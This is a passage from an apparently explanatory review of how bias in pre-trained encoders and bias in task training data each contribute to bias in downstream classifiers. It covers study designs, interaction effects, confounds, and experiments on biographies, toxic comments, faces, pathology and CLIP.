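In the simplest correlation study, researchers score several encoders for bias, train a classifier on each, and check whether the most biased classifiers have the most biased encoders. Researchers can also use a single encoder and correlate two scores across occupations, such as how strongly the encoder associates "nurse" with women and how wide the classifier's TPR gap is for nurses.

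A high correlation across occupations means that the bias has a similar pattern in the encoder and the classifier, but not that a less biased encoder would have produced a less biased classifier. If nursing is associated with women in both the pre-training text and the biographies, the two scores will rise together even when the classifier has learned its bias entirely from the biographies. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because the encoder score may be a poor measure of the associations that matter for the task.

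### Changing the encoder

Swapping in a control encoder gives more direct evidence, but close matches are rare because pre-training is expensive and published encoders differ in many ways. Researchers can train small matched encoders themselves. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained one image encoder to recognise gender and others to recognise attributes such as hats. Sometimes this is impractical. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, could not build a balanced control for the *Bias in Bios* data because the biographies are so uneven.

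A different kind of control is a model trained from random weights on the task data alone. It lacks the encoder's bias, but it also lacks everything useful that pre-training provides, so comparing it with the pre-trained model measures the effect of pre-training as a whole.

Editing keeps the original encoder and alters one property before task training. One technique finds directions *v*ⱼ in the vector space that carry gender, then replaces each vector *h* with

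*h* − γ × Σ (*h* · *v*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ.

Setting γ to 1 removes the gender component, a value between 0 and 1 removes part of it, and a negative value strengthens it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) varied γ from −50 to 50 in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, which is something like a dose-response test. If a classifier's bias rose and fell with γ, that would be stronger evidence of transfer than a single comparison.

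Another way to edit an encoder is to continue pre-training it on altered text. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did this for 50,000 steps on sentences with "he" and "she" randomly swapped. Comparing each edited encoder with its own original controls for architecture and earlier training. If the classifier's bias stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because either the encoder's bias had little influence or the edit removed what the bias test detects but left traces that the head could still use.

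### Crossing encoders with task data

A swap or an edit shows the encoder's effect for one set of task data, but the effect may differ for another. Researchers can check this by training every encoder on every dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to trace cognitive biases in language models, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained all four combinations of two pre-trained models and two instruction datasets, three times each. They considered that the biases might follow the pre-trained model, the instruction data, or a more complicated mixture.

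The two models differed in both architecture and training text, so a bias that followed the model could have come from either. The result also depends on which encoders and datasets are crossed. If the encoders are similar and the datasets very different, the data will look like the main source of bias, and in the reverse case the encoder will.

An invented example with two encoders and two sets of task data shows what the design adds. The figures are TPR gaps between men and women.

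| | Balanced task data | Skewed task data | Effect of the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control encoder | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.07 |
| Biased encoder | 0.06 | 0.20 | +0.14 |
| Effect of the biased encoder | +0.01 | +0.08 | |

The gap is 0.05 with the control encoder and balanced data, and 0.20 with the biased encoder and skewed data. If a researcher changes the encoder first, the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.06, and skewing the data then adds 0.14. If the researcher skews the data first, the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.12, and the biased encoder then adds 0.08. The encoder accounts for 7% of the total increase in the first case and 53% in the second. Both calculations are correct, and the four figures give no reason to prefer either order.

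The discrepancy is the interaction between the two factors. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the standard formula from epidemiology, which here comes to

0.20 − 0.06 − 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.07.

The full change of 0.15 consists of 0.01 from the encoder alone, 0.07 from the data alone and 0.07 that appears only when both are present. This last part may arise because a head trained on skewed data can use gender to predict occupation, and does so more successfully when a biased encoder makes gender easy to read from its vectors. A head trained on balanced occupations would gain little from using gender, even with the same encoder.

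That last 0.07 cannot be divided between the encoder and the task, because removing either factor removes all of it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect on the disease without the other, so the cure cannot be divided between them. If the fourth gap in the table had been 0.13, there would have been no interaction, and the encoder would have accounted for 0.01 regardless of which factor was removed first.

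Whether two factors interact also depends on whether gaps are compared as ratios or as differences. If the fourth gap were 0.144, skewing the data would multiply the gap by 2.4 with either encoder, so the factors would not interact in ratios. They would still interact in percentage points, since the skew would add 7 points with the control encoder and 8.4 with the biased one.

### Regression and mediation analysis

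Regression can use data in which nobody has controlled what varies. Researchers fit an equation such as

classifier bias = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × encoder bias + *b*₂ × task-data bias + error,

where each observation might be one occupation in one classifier. The coefficient *b*₁ estimates how much classifier bias changes with encoder bias when task-data bias stays the same. This removes the common cause that undermines a simple correlation, as long as the variables capture it. In Steed and colleagues' regression for biographies, the encoder's coefficient changed sign once they added the share of women in each occupation.

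That instability is typical of closely related predictors. If the encoder score is a noisy measure of the encoder's real associations, *b*₁ will also tend to be too close to zero, and the regression may attribute some of the encoder's effect to the task data.

An equation of this form also assumes no interaction between the two biases. Fitted to the four gaps in the example, it gives 0.045 for the encoder and 0.105 for the data, which are the averages over the two orders, and it misses each gap by 0.0175. Adding a term for the product of the two biases would recover the interaction. Without that term, the estimates depend on which cases the researcher collected. For example, if all the available task data were skewed, the estimate for the encoder would be 0.08 instead of 0.045.

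Mediation analysis starts with an earlier cause, such as a shortage of women in the text used to train both the encoder and the classifier. The shortage can affect the classifier directly, through the task data, or indirectly, by changing the encoder, which is called the mediator. To estimate the indirect effect, researchers change the encoder as the shortage would have changed it but hold the task data fixed.

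Estimating the indirect effect still requires choosing which task data to hold fixed. In the example, the effect is 0.01 with balanced data and 0.08 with skewed data. Maity and colleagues trained only three of the four combinations of encoder and task data, leaving out the control encoder with skewed data. Applied to the example, their method would assign 0.01 to the encoder and 0.14 to the direct path, and it could not detect the interaction between encoder and task data. They point out that the more usual split pairs the effects the other way, which here would assign 0.08 to the encoder and 0.07 to the direct path.

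Ikram and VanderWeele avoid the choice by reporting the interaction separately. They divide the total effect into four parts, which in the example are a direct effect of 0.07, a purely indirect effect of 0.01, a "mediated interaction" of 0.07, and a fourth part that is zero because the encoder is unbiased when there is no shortage. With more mediators, there are more possible answers. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines eight versions of the indirect effect that passes through two mediators in turn.

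### What to report when the factors interact

The most informative report gives all four gaps, so that readers can calculate whatever they need. A particular decision usually has a definite figure. A developer who has to use skewed data but can choose the encoder can expect the control to narrow the gap by 0.08. One who has already committed to the biased encoder can expect balanced data to narrow it by 0.14. These figures should not be presented as shares of a total, because either change alone would remove the interaction, and so they add up to more than 0.15.

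To assign one number to each factor, a developer can use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses it this way in machine learning. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, explains that averaging over orders is equivalent to dividing each interaction equally among the factors involved. In the example, the encoder gets 0.01 + 0.07/2 = 0.045 and the data get 0.105. The equal division is a convention, and replacing the encoder would not change the gap by 0.045.

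Testing every combination of *n* two-way factors, such as the type of head or the amount of task data, requires training 2ⁿ classifiers, so four factors need 16 and ten need 1,024. Jansma shows that randomly sampling the orders can estimate the averages with far fewer runs, but this does not recover the individual interactions.

### Confounds

Encoders that differ in bias usually differ in accuracy too. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, classifiers built on pre-trained RoBERTa reached 86.3% accuracy on biographies and 94.3% on detecting toxic comments. Without pre-training, the figures were 80.4% and 67.4%. Lower accuracy can widen the gap between groups, if the extra errors fall mainly on one group, or narrow it. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap. An edit that damages the encoder may therefore seem to reduce bias. A rough control is to damage the encoder without targeting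 gender, for instance with the random noise that Steed and colleagues added to some of their models.

A difference in decision thresholds alone can look like an encoder effect. Suppose a classifier's scores for real surgeons follow a bell curve for each gender, with equal spread, and the men's average is half a standard deviation higher. A threshold midway between the two averages finds 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a gap of 0.20. With the same scores, a threshold 1.5 standard deviations below the women's average finds 98% of the men and 93% of the women, a gap of about 0.04. If one encoder leads to a classifier that makes fewer positive predictions than another's, comparing their TPR gaps will therefore mix that difference with any difference in bias. Wang and Russakovsky avoided this by matching the share of positive predictions to the true share of positives, as they had on COCO.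 Researchers can also report a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

Chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect under study. Sellam and colleagues pre-trained BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training text. On each frozen encoder they trained a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, then correlated its gender bias for 60 occupations with US labour statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pre-training runs. Their swapped-pronoun edit lowered the correlation by 0.162 on average, so comparing one original encoder with one unrelated edited encoder could easily have shown an increase. Pairing each edited encoder with its original made the reduction clear.

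The team could not pair the encoders they had pre-trained from scratch on swapped text. These had a correlation 0.064 lower than the edited ones. To test whether that could be chance, the team repeatedly resampled their encoders and test occupations and counted how often the difference reversed. It reversed in 0.5% of samples when they resampled only the encoders, 5.3% when they resampled only the occupations, and 13.2% when they resampled both, so ignoring either source of chance would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

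Interactions are even harder to measure. If the four gaps in the example were estimated independently, each with a standard error of 0.02, the encoder's effect of 0.08 would have a standard error of 0.028 and would be clearly distinguishable from zero. The interaction combines all four gaps, so its standard error would be 0.04, and an estimate of 0.07 could be due to chance. Standard errors are larger still for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size, and withholding judgement on anything smaller.

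The last confound is that pre-training text and task data come from the same culture. They may even share text, since the biographies come from Common Crawl, a popular source of pre-training data. With equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the classifier may still learn from the wording of the biographies a stereotype that the encoder already encodes. Shared culture can also hide an encoder's contribution, because a control encoder pre-trained on similar web text probably has much the same associations. Swapping it in may leave the gap unchanged even though both classifiers inherited part of the gap from their encoders.

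## The view that the encoder carries the bias into the classifier

On one account, pre-training determines much of a classifier's bias before anyone collects task data. Even if a developer balances the training examples, the classifier's head receives only the vectors that the encoder produces from them. Support for this view comes from the algebra of linear heads and from experiments that change the encoder while keeping the task data fixed.

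### What the encoder fixes and what training the head can change

A linear head with weights *w* gives an input with vector *z* the score *w* · *z*, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. The average of these scores over a group equals the score of the group's average vector. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of two groups, the gap between their mean scores is

*w* · μ₁ − *w* · μ₀ = *w* · (μ₁ − μ₀).

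Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *FairSSL* to work out what pre-training can guarantee about the fairness of a linear classifier. The identity also applies to classifiers built on speech encoders and to reward models, which typically use a linear head to score a language model's answers. When the encoder is frozen, μ₁ − μ₀ is fixed, and training the head changes only *w*. The gap disappears if the two averages are equal or if *w* is at right angles to the difference between them.

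Suppose an encoder's vectors contain just two numbers, the first rising with surgical vocabulary and the second with masculine wording. Among real surgeons, men average (2, 1) and women (2, −1), a difference of (0, 2). A classifier head with weights (1, 0) gives both groups the same average score, while one with weights (1, 0.5) scores men 1 point higher. If a second encoder also gives women a lower first number, so that they average (1.4, −1), the difference becomes (0.6, 2) and the head with weights (1, 0) scores men 0.6 points higher. Weights of (1, −0.3) would close this gap by raising the score for feminine wording, but training for accuracy would produce those weights only if they fitted the labels better.

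The encoder also affects which weights the head learns. Developers usually penalise large weights when they train a head. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty favours directions along which the vectors vary a lot. If the variance along a direction is λ, spreading the scores by *v* along it adds *v*²/λ to the penalty. With a variance of 100 along a gender direction and 1 along a direction for surgical vocabulary, a spread of one unit adds 0.01 to the penalty if it comes from gender and 1 if it comes from vocabulary. When both predict the labels in the task data, the penalty pushes the head towards using gender.

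Holstege and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the vectors to vary equally in every direction before training the head. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy for the least accurately classified combination of bird and background rose by 13.5 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy also rose on CelebA, photographs of celebrities' faces, where the head predicted hair colour and gender was the misleading cue. On a text dataset, the difference was not statistically significant. The team had already fine-tuned these encoders on the same tasks, so the variances they equalised came partly from the task data.

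Equal mean scores do not guarantee equal error rates, since one group's scores may be more spread out than the other's. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure of how far an encoder separates two groups, total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all regions of the vector space, between the probability that a vector from one group falls in the region and the probability that a vector from the other group does. A head predicts positive for the vectors in one such region, so the TPR gap among real surgeons cannot exceed the distance between male and female surgeons' vectors. If that distance is 0.05, no head of any kind can have a TPR gap above 5 points.

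Alloula and colleagues prove a related limit on the influence of the task data. If the distance is at most ε for each label, changing the mix of groups in the task data changes either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. They tested this on two chest X-ray encoders, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pre-trained on more than a million images. Both encoders separated images more by view or procedure than by the patient's gender or ethnicity. Balancing the task data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

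These limits constrain a classifier only when the groups' vectors are close together. An encoder that separates the groups well makes a large gap possible, but the head and the task data determine whether one appears.

### The span argument

Some sensitivities may survive because nothing in the task data affects them. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, make this argument for a linear classifier that someone has pre-trained on a large dataset and then trains further on a small one. Call its pre-trained weights *w*₀. In logistic regression, a training step on an example *x* with label *y*, either 0 or 1, changes the weights by

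−η × (σ(*w* · *x*) − *y*) × *x*,

where η is the step size and σ turns a score into a probability. Everything in front of the final *x* is a single number, so each step adds some multiple of a training example to the weights. After any number of steps on *n* examples,

*w* = *w*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The added part lies within the span of the task examples, the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. If a direction *u* is at right angles to every example, each product *x*ᵢ · *u* is zero, so *w* · *u* = *w*₀ · *u*. The classifier therefore responds to *u* exactly as it did before the further training. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than numbers in each input.

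Suppose the pre-trained weights are (1, 0.5, 2) and the third input value is zero in every task example. Training can change the first two weights, but the third stays at 2. If a later input has a 1 in the third position, that weight adds 2 to its score, however accurate the classifier was on the task data.

A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink the third weight too, but the effect can be tiny. With the settings Salman and colleagues used to fine-tune a network on 970 photographs, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by less than 0.1%.

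The proof does not extend to deep networks. Their layers share weights across many features, so training on images without a feature can still change the response to it. With a frozen encoder and a new head, there are also no old head weights to preserve. Instead, adding the feature to an input shifts the encoder's output vector by some amount δ and the score by *w* · δ. If the task examples never contain the feature, training does not directly penalize a large *w* · δ.

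### Planting a bias and measuring what the classifier inherits

To test deep networks, Salman and colleagues added a known bias to the pre-training data. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pre-trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the altered data. As a control, they pre-trained a second network on unaltered ImageNet. They then trained classifiers for other tasks from each network and measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image led to a misclassification. They also studied associations between ordinary objects, an association between age and gender, and biases already present in ImageNet.

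| Bias in the pre-training data | Task data | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Inherited | Inherited, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random in all classes | Not fully removed | Removed |
| People appear with dogs but not cats | No people | Inherited | Inherited |
| Mostly old men and young women | Age balanced within each gender | Inherited | Inherited |
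| ImageNet's own link between a pattern and a class | Classes unrelated to the pattern | Inherited | Inherited |

Classifiers inherited the sensitivity even when only a small fraction of the pre-training images had the square. When more of the dog images had it, the original ImageNet model became more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the classifiers built on it showed no clear trend.

The team repeated the basic test with other network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a frozen encoder, all of them inherited the sensitivity. With full fine-tuning, they all seemed more resistant than ResNet-18, which the rest of the study used. The study's other results on full fine-tuning therefore come from the design that seemed most prone to inheriting the bias.

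Adding squares to the task data at random makes the square useless for predicting any label, and under full fine-tuning this removed the bias. Well-designed task data can't always make an encoder's biases harmless, though, because the developer must know about the bias and have examples that break it. Such examples are easy to make when the bias involves a square that can be pasted onto a photograph. The remedy also requires updating the encoder, which a team cannot do if it shares one frozen encoder between many tasks.

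Another objection is that a yellow square is a poor substitute for a social bias. The square always looks the same and is unrelated to the rest of the picture, whereas gender affects many features of a face, some of which also change with age. Salman and colleagues addressed this with CelebA. They pre-trained one network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, and a control network on 2,500 of each. They then trained age classifiers from both networks on 10,000 new faces, half old and half young within each gender. They used three versions of this new dataset, in which 100%, 80% and 50% of the faces were women's.

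In all three versions, classifiers from the biased network were more sensitive to gender than those from the control, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. The span argument cannot explain this in the version with equal numbers of men and women, because the task data contained plenty of both. The frozen-encoder result may follow from the algebra of linear heads. If pre-training placed men's faces nearer to old faces along the directions that distinguish age, a head that uses those directions will tend to give men higher scores for "old".

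This experiment also connects inheritance with amplification. Age and gender were unrelated in the task labels, so any association between them in the predictions is stronger than in the labels. The association was stronger in classifiers built on the biased network than in those built on the control, so at least part of it came from the encoder.

However, the conditions strongly favoured inheritance. The pre-training task was the same as the final task, and the pre-training labels linked gender to age directly. Most encoders learn from general text or images without any labels for the later task. The experiment shows that an encoder can pass on a social bias even when the later training data is balanced, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is with an ordinary encoder.

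The experiment with dogs and cats also kept the same task throughout. In the biased pre-training set, dogs appeared with people and cats did not. The team then trained classifiers on 485 photographs of each animal with no people in them. The classifiers remained highly sensitive to people under both training arrangements. Even the network pre-trained without photographs of people seemed to respond slightly to people, perhaps because of other objects that often appear alongside them.

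Finally, Salman and colleagues looked for biases that nobody had planted. The standard ImageNet model tends to predict "chainlink fence" when an image contains a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" when it contains a yellow circle. CIFAR-10 has neither class. When they overlaid these patterns on CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of classifiers built on the ImageNet model shifted heavily towards particular classes, while networks trained from scratch still spread their predictions almost evenly. The fence pattern had similar effects on classifiers for birds, flowers, food and scenes.

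This is good evidence that the sensitivity came from pre-training, but weaker evidence about social bias. A response to fences creates a difference between groups only if fences appear more often in one group's photographs or if the response differs between groups.

### Under-represented groups in contrastive pre-training

An encoder can also cause harm by failing to separate groups. This can happen in contrastive learning, a common form of pre-training without labels. It places the vectors of similar examples, such as two crops of one photograph, close together and pushes those of other examples apart. Maity and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class at a time to 1% of its images, pre-trained an encoder on the remaining images in the dataset, and compared it with an encoder trained on the full, balanced set.

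The vectors of the scarce class moved towards those of a similar class. When automobiles were scarce, their average distance from trucks fell to 0.78 of its value in the balanced encoder. When deer were scarce, their distance from horses fell to 0.85, and when airplanes were scarce, their distance from ships fell to 0.89.

Their mathematical model, which represents similarities between examples as links in a network, helps explain the collapse. Suppose each example in one group is linked to every example in that group, to 40% of those in a second group, and to none in a third. If the groups are the same size, 29% of each example's links go to the second group. If the first group shrinks to 1/64 of the data and the other two stay equal in size, 93% do. Training therefore pulls the small group mostly towards the second group. The small group also contributes little to the force that pushes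 different examples apart.

In the model, the two groups' vectors become identical once the small group falls below about 1/64 of the data, provided the groups have enough links between them. With only 10% of the possible links, the vectors remain different. If the vectors are identical, no classifier head can distinguish the groups, however much balanced task data a developer collects.

Maity and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the harm in a classifier came through the encoder. They trained linear heads and measured how often the classifiers mistook automobiles for trucks. The rate was 79.8 percentage points higher than in the fully balanced case when automobiles were scarce in both pre-training and the task data. It was 6.2 points higher, or about 8% of the total increase, when automobiles were scarce only in pre-training. The other 73.6 points include the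 direct effect of the scarce task data and any interaction between the two stages.

The encoder's share depends on the pre-training method, and rose from 6.2 points to 14.5 with SimSiam, a second form of contrastive learning. The encoder also lowered a class's overall accuracy by more than the confusion between one pair suggests. In the main experiment, a scarce class from one of the three similar pairs lost 7.9 to 15.5 points of accuracy through the encoder alone. Balanced task data would not have prevented that loss, but scarce task data caused a much larger one.

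Maity and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the occupational biographies, using a version of BERT they had trained further on the biographies with a contrastive method. On average, the vectors of female surgeons were closer to those of female dentists than to those of male surgeons, with a ratio of 0.95 between the two distances. The vectors of female attorneys were likewise closer to those of female paralegals than to those of male attorneys, with a ratio of 0.94.

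The team then trained a classifier with the examples reweighted so that men and women counted equally within each occupation. The classifier correctly identified male and female surgeons at similar rates, but when it made errors, it tended to label the women as dentists and the men as physicians, a difference that a TPR gap does not measure. For attorneys, the bias in the vectors did not produce a matching difference in errors. The team suggests that the head may use only some of the directions in the vectors, as the algebra allows.

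Reweighting removed the gender gap for nurses but only reduced it for DJs and models. This is consistent with a bias in the encoder that task data cannot fully correct. But there was no balanced control encoder, so the remaining gaps could also come from differences in how men and women write about those jobs.

### Evidence from newer encoders

Pathology offers some of the clearest recent tests, because each hospital's stains and scanners leave recognisable traces in its images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten encoders for tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these encoders misclassified a cancer type, they did so because they confused the image with images of other types from the same hospital.

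In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task data bring out an encoder's hospital bias. They froze six pathology encoders and trained classifiers on sets of slides in which the link between diagnosis and hospital ranged from none to complete. The test slides had no such link. Accuracy fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, but it held up much better with some encoders than with others. With one method of combining a slide's image patches, balanced accuracy averaged across four datasets and all link strengths was 85.0% for the encoder CONCH and 67.3% for KAIKO. CONCH was among the encoders with the weakest hospital signal, and KAIKO had the strongest.

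The task data were the same for both encoders, but CONCH may simply represent tissue better. KEEP, another encoder with a weak hospital signal, scored lowest of the six on one breast cancer dataset, at 54.8%. The decline as the training link grew also suggests that the encoder's bias interacts with the task data.

An encoder's biases can depend as much on how it is trained as on its training data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced which parts of two images made an encoder treat them as similar. For garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a written logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained only on images, relied on the truck itself. CLIP learned by matching images to text, which makes any writing in an image useful. When the team added a logo to every image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from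 85.0% to 80.5%. But in photographs of people holding fish, all three encoders focused on the people.

In the same study, a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, had a false positive rate of 40% on one of its two sources of X-rays and made no errors on the other. The encoder represented COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them. The task data also contributed to the bias, because all the COVID-19 images came from one source, so signs of an image's source were useful to the head for predicting COVID-19.

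Some tests use no classification head and no task examples, so the task's training data cannot be responsible for any bias they find. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared biases within CLIP and BLIP-2 with the results when the same encoders matched images to text directly. The biases carried over, although by the paper's own account its design does not fully establish causality. A developer who trains a head may also weaken or strengthen those biases.

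Classifiers built on more recent encoders can also depend on misleading cues. *SpurLens* (2025) trained linear heads on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The heads tended to have more difficulty recognising objects without their usual surroundings, but the effect varied greatly between classes. The study had no control encoder, so the heads could have learned this dependence from the task images.

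A classifier that inherits a bias from its encoder may still be no more biased than it would be without pre-training. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined networks whose predictions depend on where things appear in an image. ImageNet pre-training gave them some of this bias, yet after fine-tuning they seemed to have slightly less of it than networks trained from scratch. The pre-trained encoder may have kept the classifier from learning a stronger bias from the task data.

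The broadest of these comparisons, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent inheritance of bias. It used each of 29 versions of CLIP as the image encoder in systems that answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. Across 28 correlations between bias before and after task training, which covered several measures and personal attributes, no measure, task or attribute gave consistently strong results.

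Part of the reason may be that the encoders' bias was measured poorly. The version of CLIP that ranked fourth-lowest for gender bias across all the test images was the most biased of the 29 on pictures with guitars. Ramos and colleagues also found a second reason. Their training adapted each CLIP model to a frozen language model, and afterwards the representations had become similar whichever version they started from, so the encoders had few differences in bias left to pass on.

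## The view that the task's training data decide the bias

The encoders that Ramos and colleagues compared became alike during task training, as one would expect if the labelled examples determine a classifier's bias and the encoder mainly affects how quickly and accurately the classifier learns. One reason for this view is that a classifier learns to use whatever helps it predict the labels, and the task data determine how much gender helps.

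Suppose women are 15% of the surgeons and 90% of the nurses in the training data. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone is a woman multiplies the odds that she is a surgeon rather than a nurse by 0.15/0.90, or one sixth. A classifier that fits these data well will use that factor whichever encoder it started from, as long as the encoder's vectors reveal gender. Full fine-tuning can also make the vectors reveal gender if they didn't before. If the developer balances the data so that women are half of each occupation, the factor becomes 1 and gender alone no longer helps tell surgeons from nurses.

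If this view is right, changing an encoder's associations should barely affect the classifier's bias, and changing the mix of the task data should affect it a great deal. The best-known test on text confirmed the first prediction and contradicted the second.

### Altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues called the opposing view the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on two tasks, fully fine-tuning the base version of RoBERTa each time. The first task was to predict occupations from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, with the identifying pronouns already deleted. To score the encoder's bias for an occupation, they put "she" and "he" into sentences such as "she is a nurse" and computed

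log(*p*(she) / π(she)) − log(*p*(he) / π(he)).

Here *p* is the probability RoBERTa gives the sentence with that pronoun, and π, the same probability with the occupation masked, corrects for a general preference for one pronoun. The measure of the classifier's bias is the TPR for women's biographies divided by the TPR for men's.

The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The team chose 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", had RoBERTa complete short sentences about people described by each term, and scored how negative the 20 likeliest completions were. The classifier's bias was its FPR on harmless comments that mention the term, relative to its FPR on all harmless comments. (The formula printed in the paper uses toxic comments instead and would measure missed toxicity, but the team describes the measure as a false positive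 rate throughout.)

They then altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it. The table shows the correlation between each altered model's pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms and that of the unaltered model.

| Change to the encoder | Biographies: encoder bias | Biographies: classifier bias | Comments: encoder bias | Comments: classifier bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
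| Uniform random noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian random noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Gender edit at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

The first row, where pre-training was removed, is better evidence than the study's most quoted result, the correlation of 0.96 after the extreme gender edit. That edit shrank the encoder's bias but left the ranking of occupations much the same, with a correlation of 0.87. Removing pre-training erased the encoder's original pattern entirely, and the classifier still developed nearly the same one, so the biographies were enough to produce it.

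The sizes of the gaps were stable too. At every strength of the edit, the classifier recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. Uniform noise barely changed the encoder's pattern of bias on occupations, yet it changed the classifier's pattern more than anything else did. The noise therefore disrupted something that the pronoun score did not measure.

The comments gave weaker support for this view. Adding noise or removing pre-training modestly reduced the median bias across identity terms, but the largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not shrink, and some may have grown.

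### How much the regressions attribute to the task data

In the unaltered model, encoder bias and classifier bias correlated, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that this was because the pre-training text and the task data reflect the same culture. To check, they used a regression on the biographies to predict the logarithm of the TPR ratio from the encoder score and women's share of the occupation, with further terms for the sentence template and the model version.

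Across all the pre-trained versions, the coefficient for women's share was 0.633. When women's share of an occupation is 10 percentage points higher, the logarithm of the TPR ratio is 0.0633 higher, which makes the ratio 6.5% higher. The coefficient for the encoder score was −0.018. Cutting that score by 0.3, as the gender edit did for nurses, goes with a rise of only 0.5% in the ratio. Bias transfer would make this coefficient positive, because weakening an occupation's association with women should lower women's relative TPR.

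For the comments, the team measured bias in the task data by the share of a term's mentions that are toxic. A 10-point rise in that share was associated with a 6.3% rise in the FPR. A one-standard-deviation rise in the negativity of RoBERTa's completions was associated with a 3.7% rise.

That second comparison depends on which models it includes. The 3.7% comes from a pool where more than half the observations come from encoders damaged by noise. For the unaltered RoBERTa, which is the model a developer would use, the same calculation gives about 6% for the encoder and 7% for the task data. On toxic comments, the encoder's associations therefore predicted the classifier's bias almost as well as the comments did.

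The biographies regression also leaves much of the variation in TPR ratios unexplained. In the unaltered model, the encoder score alone accounted for 3% of it, and adding women's share raised this to 50%. The 140 observations are 28 occupations scored with five templates each, but each occupation has only one TPR ratio, so treating the five as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The difference between the two coefficients is large enough that correcting for this would not remove it, but it might remove the encoder's small negative effect.

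### Task data that never mention a group

If the task data alone determined the bias, a classifier trained without any comments that mention "gay" should not associate the word with toxicity. Steed and colleagues removed either only the toxic comments or all comments that mentioned any of the 50 identity terms, and trained classifiers with and without pre-training. The figures are again correlations with the classifier bias of the unaltered model.

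| Comments removed | With pre-training | Without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (the reference) | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments that mention the terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments that mention the terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

With pre-training, the pattern persisted after both kinds of removal. The unaltered model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and the team suspects that RoBERTa had learned this from hostile uses of the word on the web. Without pre-training, a few mentions in the task data were enough to produce the same biases, but removing those mentions eliminated them.

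Either the encoder or the comments could therefore produce much of the pattern without the other. A researcher who changed only one of them would attribute the bias to the other. This weakens the inference from the first set of experiments, and it is the reverse of an interaction in which bias appears only when both causes are present. An encoder can carry a harmful bias even if replacing it changes little, because biased task data would have supplied the same bias.

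The classifier without pre-training was much less accurate on the comments, so some of the change in pattern could reflect a generally poor classifier. Poor accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 0.64 to 0.09, because both figures come from models without pre-training.

### When a face classifier inherits its encoder's bias

Few developers have as many labelled examples as the biographies dataset, which has about 400,000. Wang and Russakovsky studied smaller datasets in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pre-trained one image encoder to tell men from women in CelebA's face photographs, which gave it a very strong gender bias. They trained three control encoders to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces instead. They then fully fine-tuned each encoder on 1,024 images to recognise each of 11 other attributes, and measured the difference between women's and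 men's false positive rates.
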